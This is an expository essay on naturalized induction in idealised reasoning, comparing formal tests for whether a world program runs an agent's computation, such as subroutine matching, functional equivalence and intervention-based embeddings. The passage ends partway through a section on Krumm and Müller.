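# How to tell whether a hypothesis about the world runs the agent's own computation

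## The problem: finding oneself inside a program that describes the world

Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent and computes it. The problem comes from the theory of idealised reasoners, which have unlimited time and memory. In the older and better understood version of that theory, the world and the agent are separate programs that exchange messages. In naturalized induction, the world is the only program, and the agent is part of what happens when that program runs. Usually nothing in the code marks where the agent is. The agent has to find itself in such a program before it can use the program as a hypothesis about its own situation, and it has proved hard to define what counts as finding itself.

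### Hypotheses with a slot for the agent

The older version starts from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. An agent sees a string of bits, one at a time, and has to guess the next one. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print bits. Before seeing any data, the agent gives a program of length L bits a weight of about 2 to the power of minus L. This weighting is called the universal prior. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets 1/1,048,576, so the agent initially trusts the shorter one 1,024 times as much. The weights have to shrink about this fast because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, and their total can't exceed one.

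The agent then learns by eliminating programs whose output doesn't match what it sees. If the 10-bit program prints a 0 where the agent sees a 1, the agent rules it out, and a 20-bit program that got every bit right gains part of its probability. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, recounts the main result, which is that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some computable probability distribution generates the bits.

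AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, adds actions to this scheme. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions so far as input and returns the next percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write the weight of a sequence of percepts as the sum of 2 to the power of minus L, where L is a program's length, over every program that returns those percepts given those actions. A program must produce the percept for each step after reading only the actions up to that step. To choose an action, AIXI considers every sequence of actions up to some horizon, calculates the expected reward of each under the programs that still fit the data, and takes the first action of the best sequence.

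In this setting, the question "what would happen if I did something else?" is easy to answer by running the same program on a different input. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to a man called Alexei who plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and never has to wonder where in the game he is. The paper's other character, Emmy, has no controller because she is part of the world she is trying to influence.

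An AIXI-style environment receives only the agent's action. Soares describes a game in which the outcome also depends on how the agent calculates. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. Taking one prize in the permitted way gives a reward of 1. Cracking the box open gives 10 but needs a very heavy calculation, and a thermometer in the box destroys everything if the agent runs too hot.

### Programs with no slot

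A world program computes the whole history of a world and takes no actions as input. If the agent exists in that world, it exists as part of the program's run. The agent knows itself as an agent program, written A from here on, which is the source code whose running it identifies with itself. It has A and a list of world programs, and needs some relation between the two. Soares asks what it means for a Turing machine to "embed" an algorithm and reports that intuitions about this have resisted formal treatment. He says the question needs an answer because almost no Turing machine embeds any given algorithm, so it would be strange to judge the algorithm by how well it does against all of them.

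Some recent work removes the input without raising this question. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace environments with "universes", which generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent predicts its own behaviour along with everything else, and can notice that other agents resemble it. But a universe in this sense produces an alternating record of one chosen agent's actions and percepts, so the positions of that agent's actions are already known. Wyeth and Hutter study a similar agent, joint AIXI, and find that even this modest change can harm prediction. In a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the preceding action, there are uncomputable sequences of actions on which the agent's predictions never settle on the obvious answer. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever take such a sequence of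 actions.

A world program that describes physics computes fields, particles or cells, with the agent's decisions somewhere among them, rather than printing a record of this kind. Two theories start from such programs. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses its program's output by what follows from that output in all the world programs it cares about. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, is a theory about which computations physics runs. Wyeth and Hutter class both as more extreme departures from the AIXI framework and leave them aside.

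### Whether, where, and what depends on it

"Finding oneself" covers several questions which are easy to run together:

- Does the world program run A at all?
- If so, where: at which steps, and in which part of its memory?
- Which outcomes in that world depend on A's output?

Answering one of these questions need not answer the others. A world may run A to the end and then erase the result, so that A runs but nothing depends on it. A world may also run A twice. Demski and Garrabrant note that any world sufficiently larger than the agent can contain copies of it, and that copies undermine the idea that the agent has a single input and a single output. If two robots with the same code and the same past each have to decide whether to cooperate, it isn't obvious whether the code determines one action or both. Something may also depend on what A would return in a world where A never runs. Suppose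 that A finds a number by counting, and that someone in the world gets the same number from a formula and bets on it. None of A's steps occur in that world, but the number that person bets on must match A's output.

To make a decision, the agent A ultimately needs to know how the world depends on its output, but to learn from percepts it needs to know where it is. The proposed tests divide along these lines. Some search for A's code, or for a pattern in the record of the world's run that corresponds to A's own run. Others skip this search and rely on what one can prove or reasonably expect about the world, given A's output.

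### Deciding by fiat where the agent is

We don't need to search for the agent if we stipulate its location. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, do this in two examples where the environment itself computes the agent. In the first, the environment is a Turing machine with several tapes, and the agent is the bits initially on a particular tape, up to a maximum number. In the second, the environment is a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule, and the agent is a square of cells with a chosen initial pattern. Everything outside the square may start in any state.

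The value of the agent then needs no actions or percepts:

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) · [γ · u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

Here h is the sequence of states that the agent's region has gone through, π is a possible next state, and the sum runs over all such states. The term ρ(π | h) is the probability that the environment produces π next, u is a utility function, and γ is a weight that depends on the time. The best agent is the initial pattern with the highest value. In one of their examples, u is 1 as long as a pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best initial square keeps it intact for the longest expected time.

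Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, take a similar approach. They pick out finite regions of a computationally universal world, such as the Game of Life, and label one as the agent's input, another as its output and a third as its internal state. They then prove that if someone draws the boundary so that the input region is exactly the cells that can influence the internal state over some number of steps, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent acting on a separate environment, which restores the slot.

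Soares objects to Orseau and Ring that ρ has to come from outside and must already characterise our beliefs about the environment, so the formula explains little about how an agent would arrive at such beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant object that the approach relies on a sort of designer who surveys reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it, a position no embedded agent can occupy. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that genuine choice belongs to the programmers who fix the initial pattern, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. They also concede that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or vanish as soon as the two interact, after which the agent's "state" is just a window onto some part of the world. They list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework allows one to discuss. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of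 embeddedness, but they doubt its use as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

For an agent with a universal prior there is a further difficulty, and it seems to me the decisive one for the present question.

Stipulating the agent's location works for only one way of laying out the world in a program. "The square in the middle of the grid" doesn't refer to anything in a program that stores the same world as a graph or a compressed list of numbers, and the prior gives weight to all of these. Someone would have to state the agent's location separately for infinitely many programs. A general rule for finding the agent in every program would be the test that the stipulation was meant to replace.

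### What a test has to achieve

Three standards apply to every such rule.

The test should be well defined, meaning that A and a world program determine the answer without anyone judging what looks like the same calculation. Some looseness is tolerable. The universal prior depends on the choice of programming language, but as Lewandowski and colleagues note for the closely related measure of complexity, changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. It is a more serious problem if a harmless change of notation can change the test's answer from yes to no.

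The test should be computable, or at least not hopelessly uncomputable. The probabilities that follow from the universal prior are not computable, but a program can approach them from below. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI lacks even a weaker property, because no computable series of guesses converges to it. Embedded agents also face a more basic obstacle. Soares imagines a reasoner that considers only programs below a certain length that take at most t steps per turn. Checking these programs takes the reasoner more than t steps per turn, so the world that runs the reasoner also takes more than t steps and is not among the programs it considers. The reasoner therefore assigns its own existence a probability of zero. Soares expects any solution to be impractical and almost certainly uncomputable, but still wants one for the concepts it would supply. That seems right, and it makes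 vagueness a worse fault in a test than uncomputability.

The test should also avoid spurious matches, where it reports that A is present, or that an outcome depends on A, when intuitively this is false. Missed matches count as failures too, because a test that always answers "no" is well defined, takes no time to compute and never reports a spurious match.

### Four worlds

A small example makes it possible to compare the tests. Let A be a program that counts the primes below 100 and returns 1 if the count is odd and 2 if it is even. There are 25 such primes, so A returns 1. Now take four world programs:

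- World 1 calls A as a marked subroutine and writes down the result.
- World 2 does the same counting and writes down the result, but in rewritten, unmarked code that runs on a simulated machine.
- World 3 writes down a stored 1 and calculates nothing.
- World 4 runs every program in turn.

For the first three, intuition is fairly firm about what a good test should deliver.

| | Does A run? | Where? | Does the written number depend on A's output? |
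|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Yes | In the marked subroutine | Yes |
| World 2 | Yes | In the simulated machine's memory, while it counts | Yes |
| World 3 | No | Nowhere | No |

World 1 catches tests that fail at everything. World 2 catches tests that compare program text, since its program need not share any lines with A. World 3 catches tests that compare results, since it has the same 1 that the other two worlds write. That 1 is part of World 3's program, not left over from an earlier count.

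It is hard to say what "depends" means in the last column. In World 2, it cannot mean "A's code caused the number", because no signal passes from A's source code to the written number. The two are linked only because the same counting determines both. "Depends" also cannot easily mean "the number would be different if A returned 2", because A would return 2 only if 25 were even.

World 4 runs every program. Some programs never stop, so it cannot finish one before starting the next. Instead, it runs the first program for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on, so that every program gets as many steps as it needs. The code is short, an interpreter plus a loop, so World 4 has a large weight in the universal prior.

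Taken literally, A does run in this world, because every step of A eventually takes place there. It is hard to find a principled reason to say otherwise. A runs there only inside an interpreter, but that is also true of World 2.

Answering yes creates a problem, because World 4 also contains every other computable agent and every computable sequence of percepts that an agent could receive. If occurring somewhere in the run is enough, no computable experience counts against World 4, and an agent that accepts it learns nothing about what to expect next. Testing for dependence doesn't solve the problem either, because World 4 runs both World 3, which writes a 1, and a variant of World 3 that writes a stored 2, so both numbers appear in it whatever A returns.

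Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, reports Hutter's view that theories positing a great many universes lack predictive power, and that a theory should count as complete only when it also describes how to extract the observer's experience from the computed universe. The preferred theory is then the one with the smallest total length of the two descriptions. On this view World 4 is incomplete, and its shorter description of physics may be offset by a longer description of how to find the observer. Leuenberger adds in a footnote that the extracting program need not copy part of the world's history and may perform any computation on it. Such a program could ignore World 3 altogether and count the primes itself.

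## Comparing code, behaviour and recorded bits

The simplest way to look for A in a world program is to search the program's text. *When Does One Program Embed Another?* (2016), an essay that tries out several definitions of embedding, starts with the case where one program calls another as a subroutine. A subroutine is a block of code that the rest of the program can run to get a result. World 1 calls A this way, so a search of its text finds both A and the line that uses A's result.

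The test needs a programming language in which calls are visible. They are easy to see in lambda calculus, whose programs consist entirely of functions applied to one another. But according to the essay, translating a program into lambda calculus can multiply its length, while the theory behind the universal prior allows only a fixed number of extra bits. The essay therefore assumes a universal machine with a call instruction like the one in computer chips.

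Finding the call in the text doesn't show that A runs. Suppose a world program first runs another program p, which never calls A, and calls A only once p has stopped. Then A runs if and only if p stops, and no algorithm can decide for every p whether it stops. Alan Turing proved this, the unsolvability of the halting problem, in 1936. Searching the text for the call is computable, but it also counts calls that never run. To test whether the call actually happens, we have to run the world program and wait, which will confirm any call that happens but may never rule one out.

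Missed matches are a worse fault. If someone renames A's variables, or swaps two lines whose order doesn't matter, the text no longer matches although the calculation is the same. Rewriting rules could undo these changes. But World 2 runs its code on a simulated machine with its own instructions, and the rules would have to cover every machine that a program could simulate. The essay sets the subroutine test aside because the interesting programs have no markings.

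### The same function

A test can ignore the text and compare behaviour. A then counts as present if some part of the world program computes the same function, which means that it returns the same output as A for every input. The two programs may even use different notations. Dershowitz (2021), writing in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the textbook definition of simulation, which uses an encoding c to translate between them. For a function f of one input, the simulating program must compute a function f′ such that

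f′(c(x)) = c(f(x)) for every input x.

Encoding the input and then running the simulator gives the same result as running the original and then encoding its output.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes the same function as A. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide which programs have a given property if the property depends only on the function a program computes, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a checker could decide whether a program computes A's function. Given any program p, we could build a new program that runs p, throws away the result, and then does whatever A does. The new program computes A's function if p stops and never returns anything if p runs forever. The checker could then be used to decide whether any program stops, which no algorithm can do.

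Despite Rice's theorem, the property is well defined, since every program either has it or lacks it, and people can still prove that particular programs have it. *How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?*, a blog post on the same problem, mentions a program that adds up all the integers from 1 to n. A short proof by induction shows that, for every n, this program returns the same number as one that evaluates n(n + 1)/2.

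The theorem also does not apply to properties of a program's text or individual steps, because two programs can compute the same function and differ in these. For example, we can decide whether a program stops within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. If A takes no input and part of the world program matches it, running that part for long enough will confirm the match. But if A accepts infinitely many inputs, no finite amount of running can confirm that the two programs agree on all of them.

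The harder problem is that a function doesn't specify how the program gets its answer. The A that counts primes takes no input, so its function is just the number 1. World 3's stored 1 also computes this function, as does every other 1 in any program, so the test can't tell World 3 from World 2.

Inputs make accidental matches rarer. If A reads ten bits and returns one bit, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2 to the power of 1,024 possible functions. But a match is still weak evidence of how the output is calculated. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes two machines that compute the same function. One returns 0 whatever number it receives, and the other exhaustively checks whether the number is prime and then returns 0 either way. A large enough table of stored answers could likewise match a program that works out each answer.

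Some of these matches are useful, as with the person who gets A's number from a formula and bets on it. But in that case, a proof that the two must agree connects the formula to A. Equal outputs alone would also connect A to World 3.

### Reductions

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, compares problems by reductions. A problem P reduces to a problem Q in polynomial time if an algorithm with access to an oracle, which answers any instance of Q in one step, can solve P in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), reductions showed that thousands of seemingly unrelated problems from physics, biology and industry are identical from the standpoint of polynomial time. We might hope to say that a world runs A if A's problem reduces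 to the problem the world program solves.

A problem in this sense is only a pairing of inputs with correct answers, so a reduction doesn't compare program runs. *When Does One Program Embed Another?* points out that a program could take no input, produce no output, and still simulate another program inside it. A reduction can't detect that simulation because the program has no inputs or outputs to relate to the other program's.

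Polynomial time is also too loose a limit. If an algorithm can solve P in polynomial time without the oracle, then P reduces to every Q, because the algorithm can ignore the oracle. All problems solvable in polynomial time therefore count as equivalent. A tighter limit, such as quadratic time, would separate some of them. According to the essay, however, the answer would then depend on the kind of Turing machine, since one kind can be polynomially slower than another.

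Even a tighter limit doesn't help for the prime-counting A, because these definitions concern how running time grows with input size, and A answers only one question. An algorithm that prints 1 answers it in constant time without an oracle, so A reduces to everything.

### Recorded bits

We can only separate World 2 from World 3 by looking at what happens during the run. The execution trace records the full contents of a program's memory at every step. A Turing machine stores its data on a tape divided into cells, so we can draw its trace as a grid with a row for each time step t and a column for each tape location l. Each square holds the bit in that cell at that step.

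Emulators show why one would expect to find A in a trace. *How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?* gives the example of playing the original Tetris, written for the Soviet Elektronika 60 computer, on a MacBook. The straightforward solution is a program that simulates the old computer's memory and processor step by step. The MacBook's trace then contains all of the old computer's calculations, though in different cells and at different times.

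Finding a computation in a system requires a map from the system's states to the computation's variables, which Wolpert and Korbel call a decoding map in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025). Engineers choose this map before they switch a computer on, but scientists have to infer or impose one for a brain, an ant colony or a turbulent flow. A different map can make the same system perform a different computation. A world program taken from a list of all programs also comes without a predetermined map.

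*When Does One Program Embed Another?* first proposes a simple map, the bit-to-bit embedding. A world program B embeds a program A if there is a computable function embed(t, l) that sends every square of A's trace to a square of B's trace containing the same bit. "Computable" means some program calculates the function and always stops with an answer.

The essay immediately points out the flaw, which is that embed can run A itself. The proof is short:

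1. Suppose that B's trace has a 0 somewhere, at step t₀ in cell l₀, and a 1 somewhere, at step t₁ in cell l₁.
2. Given t and l, embed runs A from the beginning for t steps. This always comes to an end, even if A would run forever.
3. It then reads the bit in A's cell l.
4. If the bit is 0, embed returns (t₀, l₀). If the bit is 1, it returns (t₁, l₁).

The two bits agree for every t and l, so B embeds A. The proof works for any A and uses only two bits of B.

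For example, a program can add 1 to 1 in binary using two cells. It starts with 01, changes the right cell to 0, and carries by changing the left cell to 1. This leaves 10, which is binary for 2. The world in this example has a single cell that holds 0 at step 0 and 1 at step 1.

| Step of the adding program | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, sent to world step 0 | 1, sent to world step 1 |
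| 1 | 0, sent to world step 0 | 0, sent to world step 0 |
| 2 | 1, sent to world step 1 | 0, sent to world step 0 |

All six bits match, so a world that switches on one cell embeds an addition.

The map in this example looks suspicious because it sends four squares to the same place and sends one bit from the program's first row to a later time than every bit in the second row. We could require each square to have its own destination and each later step of A to go to a later step of the world. This would exclude the map in the example, but the same trick would still work with other maps.

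A world with one cell that holds 0 at even steps and 1 at odd steps embeds every computation. We can number the squares of A's trace row by row, because A uses only finitely many cells at any step. We then map square k to world step 2k if its bit is 0 and to step 2k + 1 if its bit is 1. Square 3 goes to step 6 or 7, and square 4 goes to step 8 or 9. Each square therefore maps to a different step, when the cell holds the same bit, and the steps keep the order of the trace.

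The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for a version of this result in 1988. He claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers reconstructs the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states. Putnam divides the seven minutes into seven intervals. He groups the rock's physical states in the odd intervals as one state of the automaton and those in the even intervals as the other, so the rock alternates between the two states.

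Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only a single trace, while an automaton also has transitions that don't occur on a given run. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) responds with a deliberately weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite stretch of time every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Even this weaker claim is a problem for a test that compares only traces, because every open physical system would pass it. The same problem arises for neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports a theorem that every network meeting some minimal conditions implements every algorithm if nothing restricts the translation.

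### Limiting the map's running time

Since the map in the proof does all the computation, an obvious repair is to give it too little time to run A. *When Does One Program Embed Another?* briefly considers this and doubts it would help. It favours requiring causal structure instead, so that the match must also hold after an intervention that changes a bit in the middle of the run.

The repair has more in its favour than the essay allows. Some people object that Putnam's groupings of physical states are unnatural, and Chalmers replies that nobody has an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out such groupings. A limit on running time at least provides a precise distinction.

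*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues for such a limit. With suitable labels for its states, a waterfall can be said to play chess. But using it for chess would require an algorithm to encode a position as a state of the waterfall and then read off a move. The paper conjectures that, for any such algorithm, there is another that plays just as well without using the waterfall and needs similar time and memory.

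Complexity theorists had the same difficulty defining the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If the reduction could itself use polynomial time, every problem in the class qualified as hardest. One popular solution limits the reduction to memory that grows only logarithmically with the input's length, which is probably too little to solve all of these problems. The paper concludes that a claim of equivalence has content only if the translation uses a model of computation too weak to solve the problems.

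This rule works well on traces in favourable cases. Suppose that a world simulates A's machine at a steady pace, with 12 of its own steps for each of A's, and keeps A's cells in one block of memory. Then

embed(t, l) = (s + 12t, m + l),

where s is the step at which the simulation starts and m is the first cell of the block. For t = 1,000,000, this takes one multiplication and two additions. The map in the proof would have to run A for a million steps. We could therefore require the running time of embed to be polynomial in the number of digits of t and l.

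Under that limit, the blinking light no longer embeds everything. It still embeds programs whose bits are easy to predict, such as a simple counter, but some programs can't be predicted so easily. *How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?* cites the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that an emulator for arbitrary programs can't use far fewer steps than the programs themselves.

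A limit on how running time grows doesn't constrain the map when A's run is finite, as it is for the A that counts primes. The map can then store the whole trace as a table and look up each bit. The table may be enormous, but its size is fixed, so the limit doesn't exclude it. Complexity theory has this problem in general. For example, perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take something like 10^60 steps, which is still a constant. Excluding the table requires limiting the map's length as well.

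A tight limit can also exclude maps we want to keep. If A runs on a laptop that people carry around and switch on and off, finding its memory at a given moment may require simulating the world up to that moment, which includes running A. A limit that allows this map would therefore also allow the one in the proof.

We could give the map oracle access to the world's trace and count only the map's other steps, so that it could track the laptop as it moves. This wouldn't be enough for a program that encrypts its intermediate results or uses homomorphic encryption, which calculates with data while they stay encrypted, because such a program need not hold A's bits in any of its cells at the right time. The blog post lists both among the cases where its author's attempts at a definition failed, although the author still thinks the underlying intuition holds despite them.

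The best reason to side with the essay is a variant of World 3 that stores a recording of A's entire trace and copies it out row by row. A very fast map can recover every bit in the right place and order, so no limit on the map's running time excludes the recording, even though nothing in this world counts primes. Chalmers similarly says that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states without being a cognitive system.

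### Verdicts on the four worlds

The table shows whether A runs according to each test. The last row assumes that the map has too little time to run A and no room to store A's trace, but can read the world's trace without this counting against its time or storage limits.

| Test | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, taken literally |
| Called subroutine | Yes | No | No | No |
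| Same function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polynomial-time reduction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bit-to-bit embedding, any computable map | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bit-to-bit embedding, limited map | Yes | Depends on the rewriting | No | Yes |

World 3 passes the unlimited embedding test because its tape has a 0 on it before the program writes the 1. The subroutine test misses A in World 4 because that program consists of an interpreter and a loop, and A's code appears in memory only when the loop gets to it. The limited map needs its free access to the trace here, since the time between two steps of A depends on how long the interpreter spends on all the other programs.

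In World 2, the limited map succeeds if the simulated machine keeps a copy of each of A's bits. But the rewritten code might store its running count in a different notation, with no cell that matches A's bit for bit. The test would then fail to detect the computation, even though the code would still be counting the same primes.

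## Requiring the match to survive interventions

A recording of A's trace has all of A's bits in the right order, but no bit affects the next. If someone changed a bit in the first row, the rest of the recording would stay the same, whereas a program that was counting primes might then count differently. *When Does One Program Embed Another?* uses this difference as a test.

### Flipping a bit

We can stop a program at any step, change a bit in its memory, and let it continue. The program's rules determine how this intervention affects the rest of the run, though it may have no effect if the program never reads that bit again. The essay takes this idea from Judea Pearl's work on causality, and the idea resembles Chalmers's reply to Putnam.

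The essay keeps the function embed(t, l) and puts no limit on its running time. The bits must agree in the undisturbed runs, as before. All the other bits must also still agree if we change the bit at (t, l) in A and the bit at embed(t, l) in the world and let both programs continue.

A recording of the program adding 1 to the binary number 01 passes the earlier test. So does the one-cell world, whose map sends every 0 to the first moment and every 1 to the second. Now we flip the right cell at step 0, so the program starts from 00 instead. It has nothing to carry, so it only changes the right cell to 1, leaving 01. We also flip the matching bit in each world.

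| Step | Adding program, undisturbed | Adding program after the flip | Recording after the flip | One-cell world after the flip, read through its map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 00 | 01 | 00 | 00 |
| 2 | 10 | 01 | 10 | 00 |

Both worlds fail at step 1. The later rows of the recording come from storage, so they don't react to the flip. In the one-cell world, the flip removes the only 1, so every square the map points to holds a 0. The map worked because it pointed to squares that held the right bits in one particular run, and we can't point it to new ones because we fix it before choosing the intervention. The blinking cell that embedded every computation also fails. If the cell works by inverting itself, changing it once inverts all its later bits, and few programs react to a change that way.

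The essay requires interventions on several bits at once, though it expects that we never need infinitely many. To see why single flips aren't enough, suppose that A switches on a cell only if two other cells both hold 1, and both currently hold 0. Flipping either one alone has no effect, so a world where those two cells do nothing would pass.

The test can still miss a real copy because of timing. The map assigns each step of A to a fixed world step, but on many simulated machines an instruction takes longer with some data than with others. An intervention can therefore shift A's later steps away from the world steps the map assigns to them.

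### Bits spread over many cells

A bit of A need not correspond to a single bit of the world. The essay's example is a program that simulates physics in enough detail to contain a working transistor computer. If that computer runs A, each bit of A corresponds to an electrical charge, and recognising one charge may require reading many bits of the simulation.

In a bit-to-pattern embedding, embed(t, l) therefore returns a list of squares in the world's trace and a classifier, a function that maps the contents of those squares to 0, 1 or invalid. The classifier can differ for each t and l. To flip A's bit, we overwrite the listed squares with contents that the classifier maps to the opposite bit. There are usually many ways to do this. The essay requires the match to survive all of them, but acknowledges that a less strict rule might be enough.

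For example, a world might keep three copies of each of A's bits and use the majority value. If the copies are 000, flipping one of them changes nothing, so a map that matches each of A's bits to a single copy fails. A classifier that reads two or three 1s as a 1 succeeds, because we can flip the bit by writing 110, 101, 011 or 111, and the world treats all four as a 1. The same classifier would fail in a world that keeps three copies but uses only the first, since that world would treat 011 as a 0.

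This strict rule is very hard to satisfy in the physics simulation. A charge can be high while the atoms around it are about to fly apart, and the classifier would have to classify every such arrangement as invalid.

The rule also causes trouble in World 2 if the rewritten code stores its count of primes in decimal. A's final count of 25 is 11001 in binary, while the world stores the digits 2 and 5. The last binary bit is 1 because 5 is odd, so replacing 5 with any even digit flips the classifier's reading. But only 4 changes that bit alone, since 24 is 11000. Replacing 5 with 0 gives 20, which is 10100, so two other bits change. We can't restrict the classifier to 4 and 5, because interventions on several bits at once need other digits. A reasonable repair is to allow only changes that don't affect the readings of A's other bits.

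### A program that contains everything and a copy that stops

The essay presents bit-to-pattern embedding as the most satisfying of its proposals, but expresses uncertainty about whether it excludes every false match. The doubtful case is a "causality soup", a program that evaluates every Boolean expression in order, starting with the simplest. Boolean expressions combine 0s and 1s with operations such as AND, OR and NOT. The program stores each result and reuses it whenever the same expression occurs inside a longer one.

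We can fill in the reasoning for why this program embeds every other program:

1. Each bit in A's memory at step t + 1 is a Boolean function of bits at step t, if we include the bits that record A's current instruction.
2. Every bit in A's trace therefore has an expression that contains the expressions for the bits it came from.
3. The soup evaluates that expression from its stored results, and the map sends A's bit to the square where the soup writes the answer.
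4. If we change the answer, all the longer expressions that use it change in the same way as A's later bits.

The map has to give different bits different expressions. For example, if A starts with two 0s, the map can use 0 AND 0 for the first and 0 AND 1 for the second, so that changing one stored result doesn't affect the other.

The essay compares this to the claim that the digits of pi can compute anything because, if they are as well mixed as they appear, they contain every computable sequence of bits. It acknowledges that Boolean expressions have far more structure than the digits of pi, though perhaps less than the set of all programs. I find the match hard to dismiss, because the soup does calculate each of A's bits from the bits that determine it. But it does the same for every other agent so, as with World 4, knowing that this world contains A would not help the agent predict anything.

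In the essay's other problem case, the test misses a match. Suppose that a world runs A faithfully but also includes a check for tampering. A's actual run might have some property throughout, such as a difference between the number of 1s and 0s that stays within a certain limit. The world checks the difference at every step and halts if it exceeds the limit. Nobody tampers with A, so it runs to the end, and intuitively the world contains it. But an intervention that pushed the difference past the limit would stop the world's copy and not A itself, so the copy fails the test.

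Ordinary error checking is less of a problem. Some computers store a check bit with each group of bits and halt if the check bit doesn't match the group. A classifier can include the check bit in its list and treat any state with a mismatch as invalid. That doesn't work for the balance, because A's own altered run has the wrong balance.

This missed match seems worse to me than the soup. The agent in the guarded world decides exactly as it would elsewhere, and the world may then use the result. The copy fails the requirement only because of what would happen in runs that never take place.

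### Matching patterns with patterns

Bit-to-pattern embedding can also require too much structure from the world. Suppose A writes a bit at step 100 and doesn't use it until step 1,100. We could intervene at step 500, which would change the bit from then on but not before. The world must then have separate places for the bit before and after step 500, and the same goes for every other step in between. A world that skips the wait and stores the bit once doesn't have these separate places. According to *When Does One Program Embed Another?*, we should treat the bit as one item for as long as nothing touches it.

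In a pattern-to-pattern embedding, a relation replaces the function embed. It has the following parts:

- A frame is an ordered set of squares in a trace.
- A pattern is an ordered set of bits that fits a frame.
- An association links one pattern in a frame of A's trace with a set of patterns in a frame of the world's trace.

The embedding is a program that lists associations. For the waiting bit, an association could link the thousand 1s in one cell of A, from step 100 to step 1,099, with a single 1 in one square of the world.

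The list must cover A completely, so that in A's actual run and under every intervention, each square of A's trace belongs to a frame whose listed pattern matches what A has there. Whenever we intervene on A and make the corresponding change in the world, the world's run must still match A's according to the list. The world must have all of A's causal structure but may have more.

The essay then shows that this definition is too loose. Take a simulation of physics that contains no computer at all. It still embeds A:

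1. Use the whole trace of A as one frame and the whole trace of the simulation as the other.
2. Associate A's undisturbed run with the simulation's undisturbed run.
3. For each intervention on A, associate A's altered run with a completely different history of the simulation, in which there is a computer that runs A with that intervention.

This list meets every condition, although nothing in the real simulation computes A. The definition doesn't limit how much of the world an intervention may rewrite, so flipping one bit of A can correspond to adding a whole computer to the world. The essay says the definition needs more work. It still calls for a definition this flexible in a theory of truth where beliefs correspond to facts, because the physical sign for a belief is itself a complex pattern.

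### Emulators that skip the original's steps

We can also ask whether a world could get A's results without going through A's steps. *How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?* raises the question of whether someone could write an emulator that predicts everything on an old computer's display without performing the old computer's calculations.

An emulator can compute the results of some programs without reproducing their intermediate steps. For example, an emulator that uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 to add the integers from 1 to n never produces the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The post's hypothesis is that such shortcuts are not available in general, or, in its words, that "every emulator is unsurprising".

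The hypothesis matters for locating an agent. In one of the post's examples, a simulated person wakes up and looks out of the window. In an unsurprising simulation, we can point to the step where this happens. A simulation that reached the same results in a completely different way might have no such step. But the hypothesis wouldn't rule out World 3, because a stored answer to one question is not an emulator for arbitrary programs.

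Besides the encrypted programs, the cases that the post leaves unsolved include a program that translates the calculation into a satisfiability problem. In the version called 3SAT, each condition involves at most three true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that meet all the conditions. We can write any finite run of A this way, using a variable for each bit of its trace and conditions that make each row follow from the one before. A solver can then try every combination of values until one works, and those values are A's trace.

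The solver fails the intervention test if we look for A in those values. To pass, the later bits would have to follow A's altered run after we flip a bit. But the altered run breaks the condition that fixed the flipped bit, so the solver rejects it. The solver also doesn't have to work out the early bits before the late ones. The post suggests that such programs may make A's logical deductions in reverse order.

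The post also mentions programs that perform the intermediate steps at randomised times. A fixed timetable fails for these programs if an intervention can change the times. Encryption is less of a problem for bit-to-pattern embedding, because the classifier may be any computable function and can therefore decrypt. This should also work for homomorphic encryption if the classifier contains the key or has time to find it.

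### Decoding one machine's run from another's

Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, try to state a similar hypothesis precisely. They imagine a cook named John, whose choice of breakfast depends on memories of his late wife, and a computer in a safe that predicts the choice from a scan of his apartment. They ask whether every successful prediction must contain some counterpart of those memories, however long the prediction takes.

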